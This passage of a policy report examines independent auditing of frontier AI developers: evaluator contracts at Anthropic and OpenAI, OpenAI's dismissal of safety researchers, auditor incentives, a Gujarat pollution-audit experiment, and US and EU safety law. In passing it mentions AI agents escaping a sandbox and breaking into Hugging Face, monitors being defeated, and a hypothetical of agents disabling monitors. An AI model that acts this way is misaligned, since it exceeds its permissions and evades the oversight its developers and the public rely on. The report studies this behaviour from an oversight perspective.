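| **Anthropic: METR** | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | — | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague, outside a few excluded categories | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of architecture | Yes, and METR may say whether they were justified | No separate ban on publishing |
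| **Anthropic: SecureBio** | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report | — | — | Anthropic must approve publication | — | — |
| **OpenAI: Apollo Research** | Four claims about subversion, for agreed models and periods | Four months | Only staff whom OpenAI authorises; Apollo may suggest others | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Yes, and Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions | Apollo may test selected ones |
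| **OpenAI: METR** | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | — | — | — | — | METR may test relevant checkpoints |
| **OpenAI: Transluce** | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Six weeks | Researchers who can provide context | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Transluce may say if restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions | Transluce may test at least one, but may not publish results about models kept inside the company |
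| **OpenAI: Goodfire** | The internals of models during training runs | — | — | — | — | Goodfire may analyse models in training |

The grounds for redaction may matter most. If METR learned that Anthropic had ignored several warnings from a monitor and wrote about it, Anthropic could require METR to remove the passage only after showing that it fell within one of the agreed categories. OpenAI could ask Transluce to remove a similar passage simply because the information was not public, which is true of almost anything an auditor discovers inside a company.

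Under its terms for Apollo, OpenAI also may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. This would be hard to enforce, since a company can usually find another reason to object to a damaging fact. Apollo's right to explain how redactions affect its conclusions is probably a better protection. If Apollo wrote that OpenAI had removed the main evidence for an alarming finding, readers would at least know to ask about it.

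Anthropic's categories may also be broader than they sound. The heavy redactions that Sam McCandlish defended in November concerned the speed of Anthropic's research. That information is neither customer data nor legally privileged, and it isn't obviously a detail of architecture. CNA gives the categories only as examples, and Infobae reports that Anthropic also considers information about computing power and training too commercially sensitive to publish. If the October terms covered the redacted report, the "narrow" categories were broad enough to make an important assessment harder for readers to check.

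Transluce may not publish results about internal models, which could change the overall impression its report gives. The model mainly responsible for the July breach was an internal one. If OpenAI's tests detected deception well in the models it sells but missed it in a more capable model that it uses only internally, Transluce could publish the good result but not the bad one. It could say that OpenAI's restrictions had affected its conclusions, but could not say what it had found.

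Even an unpublished bad result would reach someone besides the managers who run the tests, because Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee. Reporting to the committee could get a problem fixed before the public hears of it. But the committee belongs to the organisation under review, so it can't give customers or governments the same assurance as a published finding.

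OpenAI's agreement with METR gives the auditor more freedom in some respects. Within the chosen training run and the agreed access, METR sets its own priorities and can change its searches and experiments as it learns more. It can also look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not yet settled its scope.

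### OpenAI's attestation rule

Under an unusual rule in its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell its staff unless Apollo can establish it independently or OpenAI provides an attestation, which is a formal statement that it is true. If OpenAI refuses to provide one, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week in October because it kept crashing. This matters for the claim that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion in internal use. If nobody was watching that week, the absence of alerts is not evidence that the models behaved well. There are three possible outcomes:

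1. OpenAI checks the engineer's account and attests to it. Apollo can then report that the monitor was off for a week.
2. OpenAI refuses, but Apollo finds a seven-day gap in the monitoring records. Apollo can report the gap because it no longer depends on the conversation, though OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential details.
3. OpenAI refuses, and Apollo has no access to the records for that week. Apollo can report that OpenAI declined an attestation and that it is therefore less sure about the claim. It can't report what the engineer said.

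The rule has advantages. The engineer might be wrong or repeating a rumour, and a published report could turn a casual remark into an accusation. An attestation is the company's formal statement, so if it later proves false, OpenAI can't blame an employee's poor memory. Because the auditor can disclose a refusal, OpenAI also has a reason not to refuse too often.

The third outcome is still a serious weakness, because readers would know that something was missing but not whether it was trivial or alarming. OpenAI would control whether they learned a fact that Apollo had every reason to believe. The process could also expose the engineer. Few people may know that the monitor was off, and if Apollo requested an attestation, OpenAI would know that one of them had probably mentioned it. Apollo could reduce this risk by looking for records first and requesting an attestation only if it found none.

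### How the terms compare with the September pledges

Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closest to what Amodei promised. METR's staff have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams, and the company can't block their report. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with them, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic can still require redactions, but METR can object to them publicly. How well this works will depend on how often Anthropic requires redactions and whether METR is willing to object.

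Amodei's promise of publication "without editorial control" applied to embedded evaluators, not to every outside review. SecureBio is reviewing one chapter of a report, so its terms don't break that promise. The promise does cover Faculty, Accenture's AI business, which Anthropic named in September as its first embedded evaluator, before the two had worked out what Faculty could see or how it would report. If Anthropic applies its policy of approving new evaluators' reports to Faculty, Faculty will lack the freedom that Amodei promised.

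OpenAI's agreements meet its promise of "editorial independence" better than its promise of "employee-like access". Apollo can publish its own conclusions, favourable or not, and Transluce says it has editorial control of its report. Both can tell readers when redactions weaken their work. But an organisation that can't show its evidence, report what employees said or discuss a whole class of models is less independent than "editorial independence" suggests. Transluce's terms restrict publication more because they ban publishing results about internal models.

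All four agreements give the assessors too little access. OpenAI limits Apollo to selected claims, models and periods, and limits Transluce to selected tests. METR's first assessment covers a single training run. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Thezvi points out that none of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the main purpose of an outside evaluator.

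Goodfire's work is hardest to compare with the pledges because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the results to make models safer. Thezvi says it looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire will also publish some of its findings, but a company can benefit greatly from expert help without giving the public an independent judgment.

OpenAI's answer, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, has some merit. Nobody had tested such arrangements at this scale, and a short pilot can reveal security problems before a company opens more of its systems. OpenAI and Transluce also plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, in which Transluce would see more models and learn how test results influence decisions to release them.

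But the lack of a standard doesn't explain why OpenAI offered less than it had promised, because there was no standard when Altman promised "employee-like access" either. Anthropic had also announced much freer terms for METR a month earlier, so OpenAI had an example to follow. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that the new agreements support its commitments under the White House accord. The accord calls for independent evaluation but doesn't specify how it should work, so it is much easier to comply with than Altman's promise.

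### The OpenAI dismissals

While the evaluators were negotiating these terms, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. On 1 October, it told AFP that an investigation had found that three employees "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the accusation included passing material to an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI did not publicly identify the organisation or the material.

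Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood during their investigation of the breach. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, he wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR had been his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details.

Balesni had worked on an agreement between companies to keep AI reasoning open to monitoring. The three researchers wrote in a joint letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". The quotation comes from *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by advocates for AI whistleblowers who strongly criticise OpenAI.

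Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which she could still see because of an error by OpenAI's IT staff, and had reported it within minutes. Her account, as Koch reports it, doesn't involve an evaluator. All three denied dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They wrote to OpenAI's board members and safety committees that the company's statements about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

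Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces OpenAI's longer reply of 9 October. In it, the company said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their letter. It also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, forgave good-faith mistakes, and was completing contracts with outside assessors.

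The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI may have a good reason not to describe sensitive information or discuss its employees in public, but withholding these details prevents anyone from checking its claim. The researchers describe only what they know and have an interest in defending their conduct. It would be wrong to conclude that OpenAI dismissed all three for talking to auditors, especially given Wang's account, or to treat the company's statement as proof that they had leaked something important.

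The case can still affect audits, because other employees have to judge their own risk without knowing what the three did. An engineer who wants to tell an auditor about a faulty monitor may wonder whether the system's name is confidential, or whether an approved conversation has gone too far beyond the agreed subject. If one of the company's official contacts for an investigation could lose his job over how he communicated with the investigators, the engineer may think it safer to stay silent, and the auditor would never know what had been left out.

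Clear written permission would help both sides. Anthropic's rule is fairly simple for employees, who can tell METR what they would tell a colleague working on the same risks, apart from a few excluded subjects. OpenAI has a list of staff authorised to speak, so its employees also know whether they may. The list could protect the people on it if OpenAI wrote down which subjects they may discuss.

The list is much less useful to employees who aren't on it. Under Apollo's terms, if one of them approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to additional employees, but this doesn't help someone who wants to raise a concern without the company knowing. The private interviews that METR asked for in October would let such a person speak before deciding whether to reveal their name to the company.

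## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Auditors, like employees, may worry about displeasing the company they audit. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC in October 2026 that an auditor with an unfavourable report has to ask, "Is my business going to dry up?" Even an auditor that charges no fee can depend on a developer for things it can't get elsewhere.

### Dependence without a fee

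The most important of these is access, because only OpenAI can let an evaluator test an unreleased OpenAI model. An evaluator that studies such models therefore needs OpenAI's goodwill even if donors pay its staff. NPR quotes METR's disclosure that working with non-public models and using companies' products without paying for all the computing "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies".

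An auditor can replace free computing more easily than access. CNBC reports that METR raised roughly \$71 million in commitments in six months. The computing credits it accepted for the Hugging Face investigation were worth less than 1% of that. METR could probably have paid for the computing itself, but it had no other source for the agents' transcripts.

An evaluator that wants to be invited back may also accept poor conditions, since the developer can turn to another evaluator that will. Daniel Kokotajlo told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". SecureBio agreed to assess Astra before release in five business days, narrowed the scope of its work to fit, and then got only four days. The AEF-1 standard says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

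Jobs and investment create less obvious pressures on auditors. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* People can also move from evaluators to developers, and someone who hopes to join a company has a reason not to embarrass it. An auditor's investors may similarly hope that a developer will buy it. Thezvi, citing The Information, writes that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than \$5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a good sign for Goodfire's independence, but another auditor's owners might have preferred to sell.

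Auditors may also have personal ties to AI company staff. METR works in a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and it has disclosed that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR would probably have to withdraw if it had to meet the independence rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated.

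Strict rules like these would be hard to apply in such a small field. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise have probably met during their careers. METR's new conflict-of-interest policy therefore balances "required skills and potential bias". This is reasonable, but METR decides for itself when someone's skills outweigh the bias.

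### Who pays the present auditors

Only a few dozen organisations in the world evaluate AI, according to Andrew Freedman, who leads Fathom, a nonprofit that wants governments to license these evaluators. METR, one of the best known, has fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the developers it assesses employ thousands.

METR is funded by donations and says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, apart from the free access and computing. Its recent fundraising is a large increase on the \$13.6 million it received in contributions in 2024. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* lists Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and Pew Charitable Trusts among its funders. Other funders have links to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump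 administration, has criticised METR's ties to people and investors connected with Anthropic. These donors have less reason than a developer to want a favourable report, though some may expect METR to find serious risks.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for Faculty's work. Accenture has a separate agreement with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses, so an unfavourable audit could cost Accenture more than the audit fee. NPR found that neither company mentioned this conflict of interest in its press release.

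Coverage of OpenAI's four agreements has focused on access, with little about money, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI pays Apollo Research, Transluce or Goodfire. Transluce and SecureBio are nonprofits, but nonprofits can charge fees. Transluce has promised AEF-1 disclosures, which should show whether OpenAI pays it.

Whoever pays, each auditor has something to gain from staying on good terms with the developer:

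| Auditor | Type of organisation | What the developer can give or withhold |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit funded by donations | Unreleased models, free computing and its place inside Anthropic |
| Apollo Research | AI safety research organisation | Further assessments after its four months at OpenAI |
| Transluce | Nonprofit | A second, longer assessment at OpenAI in early 2027 |
| SecureBio | Nonprofit | More access and wider publication rights at Anthropic |
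| Goodfire | Company that analyses models' internals | Further work with OpenAI |
| Faculty | Part of Accenture | Anthropic's fee and Accenture's other business with Anthropic |

### The developers' own rules

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. The equity rule is easy to check, but "dependence" is vaguer. Faculty might pass the financial test even though Anthropic pays it, because the fee is probably a small part of Accenture's income. METR takes no fee, but it can't do its work without Anthropic's systems, which on a strict reading is operational dependence. Anthropic seems to regard paying Accenture as temporary, since it said in a post quoted by CNBC that long-term funding should come from "pooled or government sources".

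OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period usually stops someone from moving straight between conflicting roles, such as from auditing a company to working for it or a rival. How much it helps depends on its length and whom it covers. A ban on individual evaluators taking jobs at OpenAI would not address the conflict of interest for an organisation that wants to do another assessment there. A long ban could also discourage people from becoming auditors, and Barnes has said that METR already struggles to hire enough researchers despite its funding.

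According to Mother Jones, OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams in many cases. It has a legitimate security reason to check who enters its offices. Evaluators are targets too. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers tried and failed to reach its internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes neither incident revealed sensitive information.

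But the right to approve individuals also lets a company keep out a critic, or the person most likely to find a particular fault. The company may never have to refuse anyone, because an evaluator can guess who would be unwelcome and leave them off the list. OpenAI could reduce this risk by rejecting people only on grounds agreed in advance, such as a failed security check, and letting the auditor publish the number of rejections.

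### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in another industry provides good evidence of what happens when companies stop choosing and paying their auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the two-year experiment, conducted with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in India.

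Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to have a yearly audit. Each plant hired its own auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure pollution and send a report to the plant and the regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could lose them for false reports, and could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

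The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool, rather than the plant, paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
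4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

To measure accuracy, the researchers compared each auditor's reading $a_p$ for a pollutant $p$ with the re-check $b_p$:

$$\Delta_p = \frac{a_p - b_p}{\sigma_p}$$

Here $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of the re-check readings, and dividing by it puts different pollutants on the same scale. If an auditor reported 140, the re-check found 200 and $\sigma_p$ was 60, the score would be −1, meaning the auditor had understated the pollution by one standard deviation. The researchers averaged the scores across air and water pollutants. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

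Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates (fine solids in smoke), but re-checks found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, so plants passed without their results looking suspiciously good.

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor and the pool paid |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
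| Re-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |

The changes reduced false reports of compliance by about 80% but did not end them. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned them to. This suggests the improvement came from the new incentives and not from better auditors joining the scheme.

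The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the worst polluters, which faced the harshest penalties. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had punished about one plant in ten by cutting off its water or electricity.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. They argue that the changes support one another. For example, if plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable to an auditor even with re-checks, and random assignment achieves little if the fee is too low to pay for the work.

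### What carries over to AI

AI developers choose their own auditors, as the plants in Gujarat did, and at least one developer pays its auditor. The old Gujarat system certified auditors and limited repeat audits, yet false reports were common. Licences and cooling-off periods may therefore not be enough while AI developers still choose their auditors. This isn't evidence that AI auditors falsify results. METR and its peers publish their methods and depend on their scientific reputations, so changing their incentives might improve their reports much less than it did in Gujarat.

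The biggest difference is what auditors measure. Gujarat had a legal limit of 150 milligrams of particulates per cubic metre and standard equipment to measure them. AI auditors have no agreed unit for the risk that a developer loses control of its agents.

A second team could still re-check some AI audits. If an auditor reports that a model attacked forbidden targets in 30% of test runs, the team could repeat a fifth of those runs on the same saved copy of the model. In one respect this would be easier than re-checking a factory, because the saved copy doesn't change between visits. But a judgment such as METR's conclusion that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments has no equivalent of $b_p$. Paying auditors for agreeing with a second team on questions like that might reward them for being conventional.

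Random assignment would also be harder in AI. In the experiment's first year, 42 firms audited hundreds of similar plants. There are only a few frontier AI developers, and the evaluators have different specialities, so a random draw might assign biologists to examine a training run.

Truthful audit reports also need to have consequences. Plants in Gujarat probably reduced their pollution because they expected the regulator to act on more reliable audits. An AI developer may face no comparable penalty, and better reporting would then inform the public but might not make the developer more careful.

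### Bank examiners and the team of six

Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners is based on the idea that a large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider can, so an examiner has to work inside the bank to spot dangerous risk-taking early. The same is true of a frontier developer, which is a good reason for METR's staff to work inside Anthropic instead of testing its models from a distance.

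Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he told Global Security Mag. Large banks have teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of practice. Krell expects METR's six people to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents while trying to design their own tests.

He is right that six people can't cover everything, but a small team can still find serious problems. One METR researcher defeated some of Anthropic's monitors in three weeks. Showing that no serious problem exists is much harder for a small team. Suppose 40 groups inside a developer do work that affects safety, and the evaluators can examine eight of them in a year. If one group has a serious problem and the evaluators don't know where to look, they have a 20% chance of choosing that group. Tips from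 employees would improve those odds. Even so, a report from METR's team that it had found a problem would be much stronger evidence than a report that it had found none.

Krell's test is whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models become more capable. Adding evaluators would improve coverage, but as Gyges points out, it would not give METR authority over Anthropic.

### Other ways to choose and pay

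Under pooled funding, several developers pay into a common fund that pays the auditors. If five developers each contribute \$2 million a year and one leaves after a bad report, the fund loses 20% of its income, whereas an auditor that the developer paid directly would lose the whole fee. But auditors paid from the fund still depend on the industry as a whole, especially if the contributors run the fund. Pooling also doesn't stop a developer from choosing a lenient auditor or refusing access to a strict one.

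A third party could choose the auditor instead. Fathom proposes that governments license independent verification organisations to test whether developers meet safety criteria, an idea that California has begun to adopt. Freedman told CNBC that evaluators who rely on developers for revenue might otherwise "start rubber-stamping stuff". But licensing alone doesn't take the choice away from the developer, and Gujarat's auditors were also certified. If an outside body assigned the auditors, it would need to know which of them had the right skills and could keep secrets. It would also become an obvious target for lobbying by developers and evaluators.

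Government auditors would be the closest equivalent to bank examiners. A law could give them a right of entry, so their access would not depend on a company's goodwill. However, Brundage and colleagues expect a shortage of experts to hamper public agencies, since even METR struggles to hire. Audits could also become political, because a government that wants the industry to grow quickly could tell its auditors to be lenient, and one with a grudge against a particular company could tell them to be harsh.

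Developers could try part of this without waiting for a law. Anthropic and OpenAI already work with METR, and each could approve a longer list of evaluators that meet its security requirements. An outside body could then choose evaluators from these lists and pay them from a joint fund. The companies would still decide which evaluators are secure enough, but they could no longer pick the one they expected to be most lenient.

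## What laws and voluntary accords require

An approved list of evaluators would still depend on developers agreeing to outside audits unless a law required them, and few laws do. Illinois is the only American state that will require frontier developers to hire an outside auditor, starting in 2028. Neither California nor New York requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A bill in Congress would require them nationwide. The White House accord of September 2026 calls for them but is unenforceable.

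Developers had not settled how much harm counts as a catastrophe, but California, Illinois and the federal bill all define one as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than \$1 billion in damage. OpenAI's framework sets a much higher threshold. The state laws let each company decide most other disputed points, such as which capabilities call for stronger safeguards.

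The table compares the main laws and accords. A dash means that the available summaries do not give the term. California's terms come from the text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. Illinois's terms come from the text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, except for the penalties, which come from a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft.

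| Instrument and status | Who is covered | Outside audit | What developers must publish | What they may withhold | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California SB 53**, in force | Developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations; most duties apply only above \$500 million in yearly revenue | No | A safety framework and a report on each new model | Trade secrets, and details that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security | \$1 million per violation |
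| **New York RAISE Act**, in force from January 2027 | Much as in California | No | Much as in California | Trade secrets and sensitive safety details | \$1 million, then \$3 million for each later violation |
| **Illinois SB 315**, in stages from January 2027 | As in California | Yearly, from 2028 | As in California, plus a summary of the audit and a redacted report | As in California | \$1 million, then \$3 million for each later violation |
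| **EU AI Act**, rules for general-purpose models in force since August 2025 | Companies that offer such models in the EU, with more duties for the most capable | No yearly audit, but the European Commission may evaluate a model | A summary of the training data | Trade secrets | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **EU Code of Practice**, voluntary | Companies that sign | Outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where needed | Commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards | None of its own |
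| **FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925)**, a bill | Frontier developers, in tiers by size | Yes | Model cards | — | — |
| **White House accord**, signed September 2026 | Six companies | Yes, but without detailed terms | — | — | None |

### What California requires

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company sets capability thresholds, chooses mitigations, protects model weights and manages the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. The law doesn't set the thresholds itself. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain what they do.

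The law makes a company's own promises enforceable. If a large developer breaks its framework or makes a materially false statement about following it, the state attorney general, and no one else, can seek a penalty of up to \$1 million. The company has a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) reported that, within weeks of the law taking effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating it when the company released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied the accusation.

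Making promises enforceable also gives companies a reason to promise less. Under SB 53, a developer can change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A change like Anthropic's, which withdrew its commitment to pause, would therefore be lawful if the company announced and explained it. The law doesn't forbid competitor clauses either.

A large developer must describe its approach to using third parties and report how far they were involved in assessing each new model. As written, the law would apparently let a company report that no third party was involved.

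SB 53 also protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not retaliate against them for reporting a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to deal with it. The law does not list outside evaluators, so an engineer who told METR about a faulty monitor might have less protection than one who told the state.

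### Why the Hugging Face breach did not have to be reported

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The deadline is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
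2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It must do this outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour.

The first three categories do not apply, because the breach injured nobody and no one has claimed that it caused \$1 billion in damage. Goyal and colleagues say the incident did not trigger mandatory reporting, because the law covers only death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

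The fourth category is the closest fit. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not to see whether agents would deceive the company, so a lawyer could argue that the exception for evaluations doesn't apply. But the state would also have to show that the agents used deception to defeat OpenAI's controls and that this materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. Escaping a sandbox through a technical flaw isn't necessarily deception.

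The gap probably did not delay disclosure here. OpenAI disclosed its role the day after it traced the attack to its agents, well within the 15 days. The gap matters more when a company would prefer to stay quiet. Under the law's definition, a company has no duty to report that hundreds of its agents broke into another business if the damage stays below a very high limit.

Shorter deadlines won't fix this. Illinois and New York allow 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). But Illinois uses the same four categories, so its deadline would not have started either. The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to fixing the problem because it names serious cybersecurity breaches and requires developers to report them within five days. It is less clear how the code would apply to an unreleased research model.

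### When the regulator sees more than the public

SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The law exempts these summaries from public-records requests. In such an assessment, a developer might find that agents used by its staff switched off a monitor in 12 of 4,000 long tasks, and trace the problem to a training method that rewarded speed.

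If the company also discussed the problem in its published framework, it could redact the training method as a trade secret, as long as it said what kind of material it had removed and why. The state could then know that a particular method had produced agents that disable monitors, while the public knew only that the company had removed a passage about training. The public wouldn't learn about the method from the state's yearly report either, because the report covers only critical safety incidents, in anonymised and combined form, and has to leave out trade secrets.

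There are good reasons to keep these reports confidential. The legislature's stated reason is that publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. A regulator also doesn't sell models, so a company can tell it about a training method without helping a competitor. Companies may also report problems more frankly if they know rivals won't read the reports.

A law that forced publication might not survive in court either. In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block another California law, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data. xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Even if that argument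 fails, a lawsuit can delay disclosure for years. Developers have less reason to fight a requirement to report confidentially.

The arrangement works only if the regulator has enough information to act. In California the developer writes the summary, and SB 53 gives the office no express right to inspect the evidence behind it. The developer must keep an unredacted version of anything it publishes, and must do so for five years. Those records would help investigators later but don't give the office an early warning.

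### The audit Illinois will require

Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 by 110 votes to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a shift from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their processes work. The law firm compares it with the EU's Digital Services Act, which already requires outside audits of large online platforms.

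From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire a third-party auditor every year. The auditor must have relevant experience and access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. In its report, the auditor must state whether the company substantially complied, describe any material departures, assess the company's internal controls, and disclose the auditor's own methods and conflicts of interest.

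This audit covers a company practice rather than a model. The auditor checks whether the developer wrote an adequate set of documents and followed them. The law doesn't expressly give the auditor a right to test models, examine weights or interview staff, although an auditor could argue that some of this is reasonably necessary. The auditor should catch a company that promised to investigate every monitoring alert and then ignored several, but might have no departure to report if the company never made that promise.

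The developer also chooses the auditor and may pay it. The law bans payment that depends on the result and bars either side from having a financial interest in the other. But it doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether Accenture's agreement to promote Anthropic's tools would disqualify Faculty. The law doesn't include random assignment or central payment, two of the changes in the Gujarat experiment.

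The rules on publication are stricter than those in most contracts between developers and evaluators. The company must publish the report and a summary of its findings within 30 days, even if they are unfavourable. It may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it has to explain what it removed.

The law requires the company to send the redacted version of the report to the state's emergency agency and attorney general, and it allows redactions even when those offices ask for access. The auditor could therefore be the only outsider who sees the full report. This protects secrets well, but it weakens the argument that the public can accept redactions because a regulator has read the full text.

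### Proposals to oversee the auditors

A separate California bill, SB 813, addressed the quality of auditors. As Senator Jerry McNerney first drafted it in 2025, the bill would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI systems. Certification would have been voluntary, but certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injury or property damage. The risk was that developers could choose the most lenient certifier and still receive that protection.

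Under AB 1405, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the same year, auditors would enrol with the state and the public could report their misconduct. Neither draft required frontier developers to have an audit. In October 2026, CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed two bills to strengthen AI safeguards. The article did not name the bills, so it doesn't establish that either proposal became law.

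The idea of approved verifiers has spread beyond California. Virginia has told officials to study it, and an early draft of federal legislation would have had the government license the organisations that audit frontier developers, according to DLA Piper (2026).

### Europe's law and its voluntary code

The EU AI Act covers more models than the American state laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of California's figure. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Act requires no yearly outside audit, but the European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model for these evaluations, including its source code. American state regulators have no comparable power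 under the laws in the table.

The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. Signatories to its safety and security chapter agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. They can skip this if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The second exception is realistic given the shortage of auditors, but it also rewards a company for not searching very hard.

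OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the whole Code in 2025. Meta refused to sign any of it, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, leaving out transparency and copyright. It later filed a lawsuit in California, where it again objected to disclosing information about its data. Meta and xAI must still obey the Act, but for the obligations covered by the chapters they did not sign, they must show compliance in other ways.

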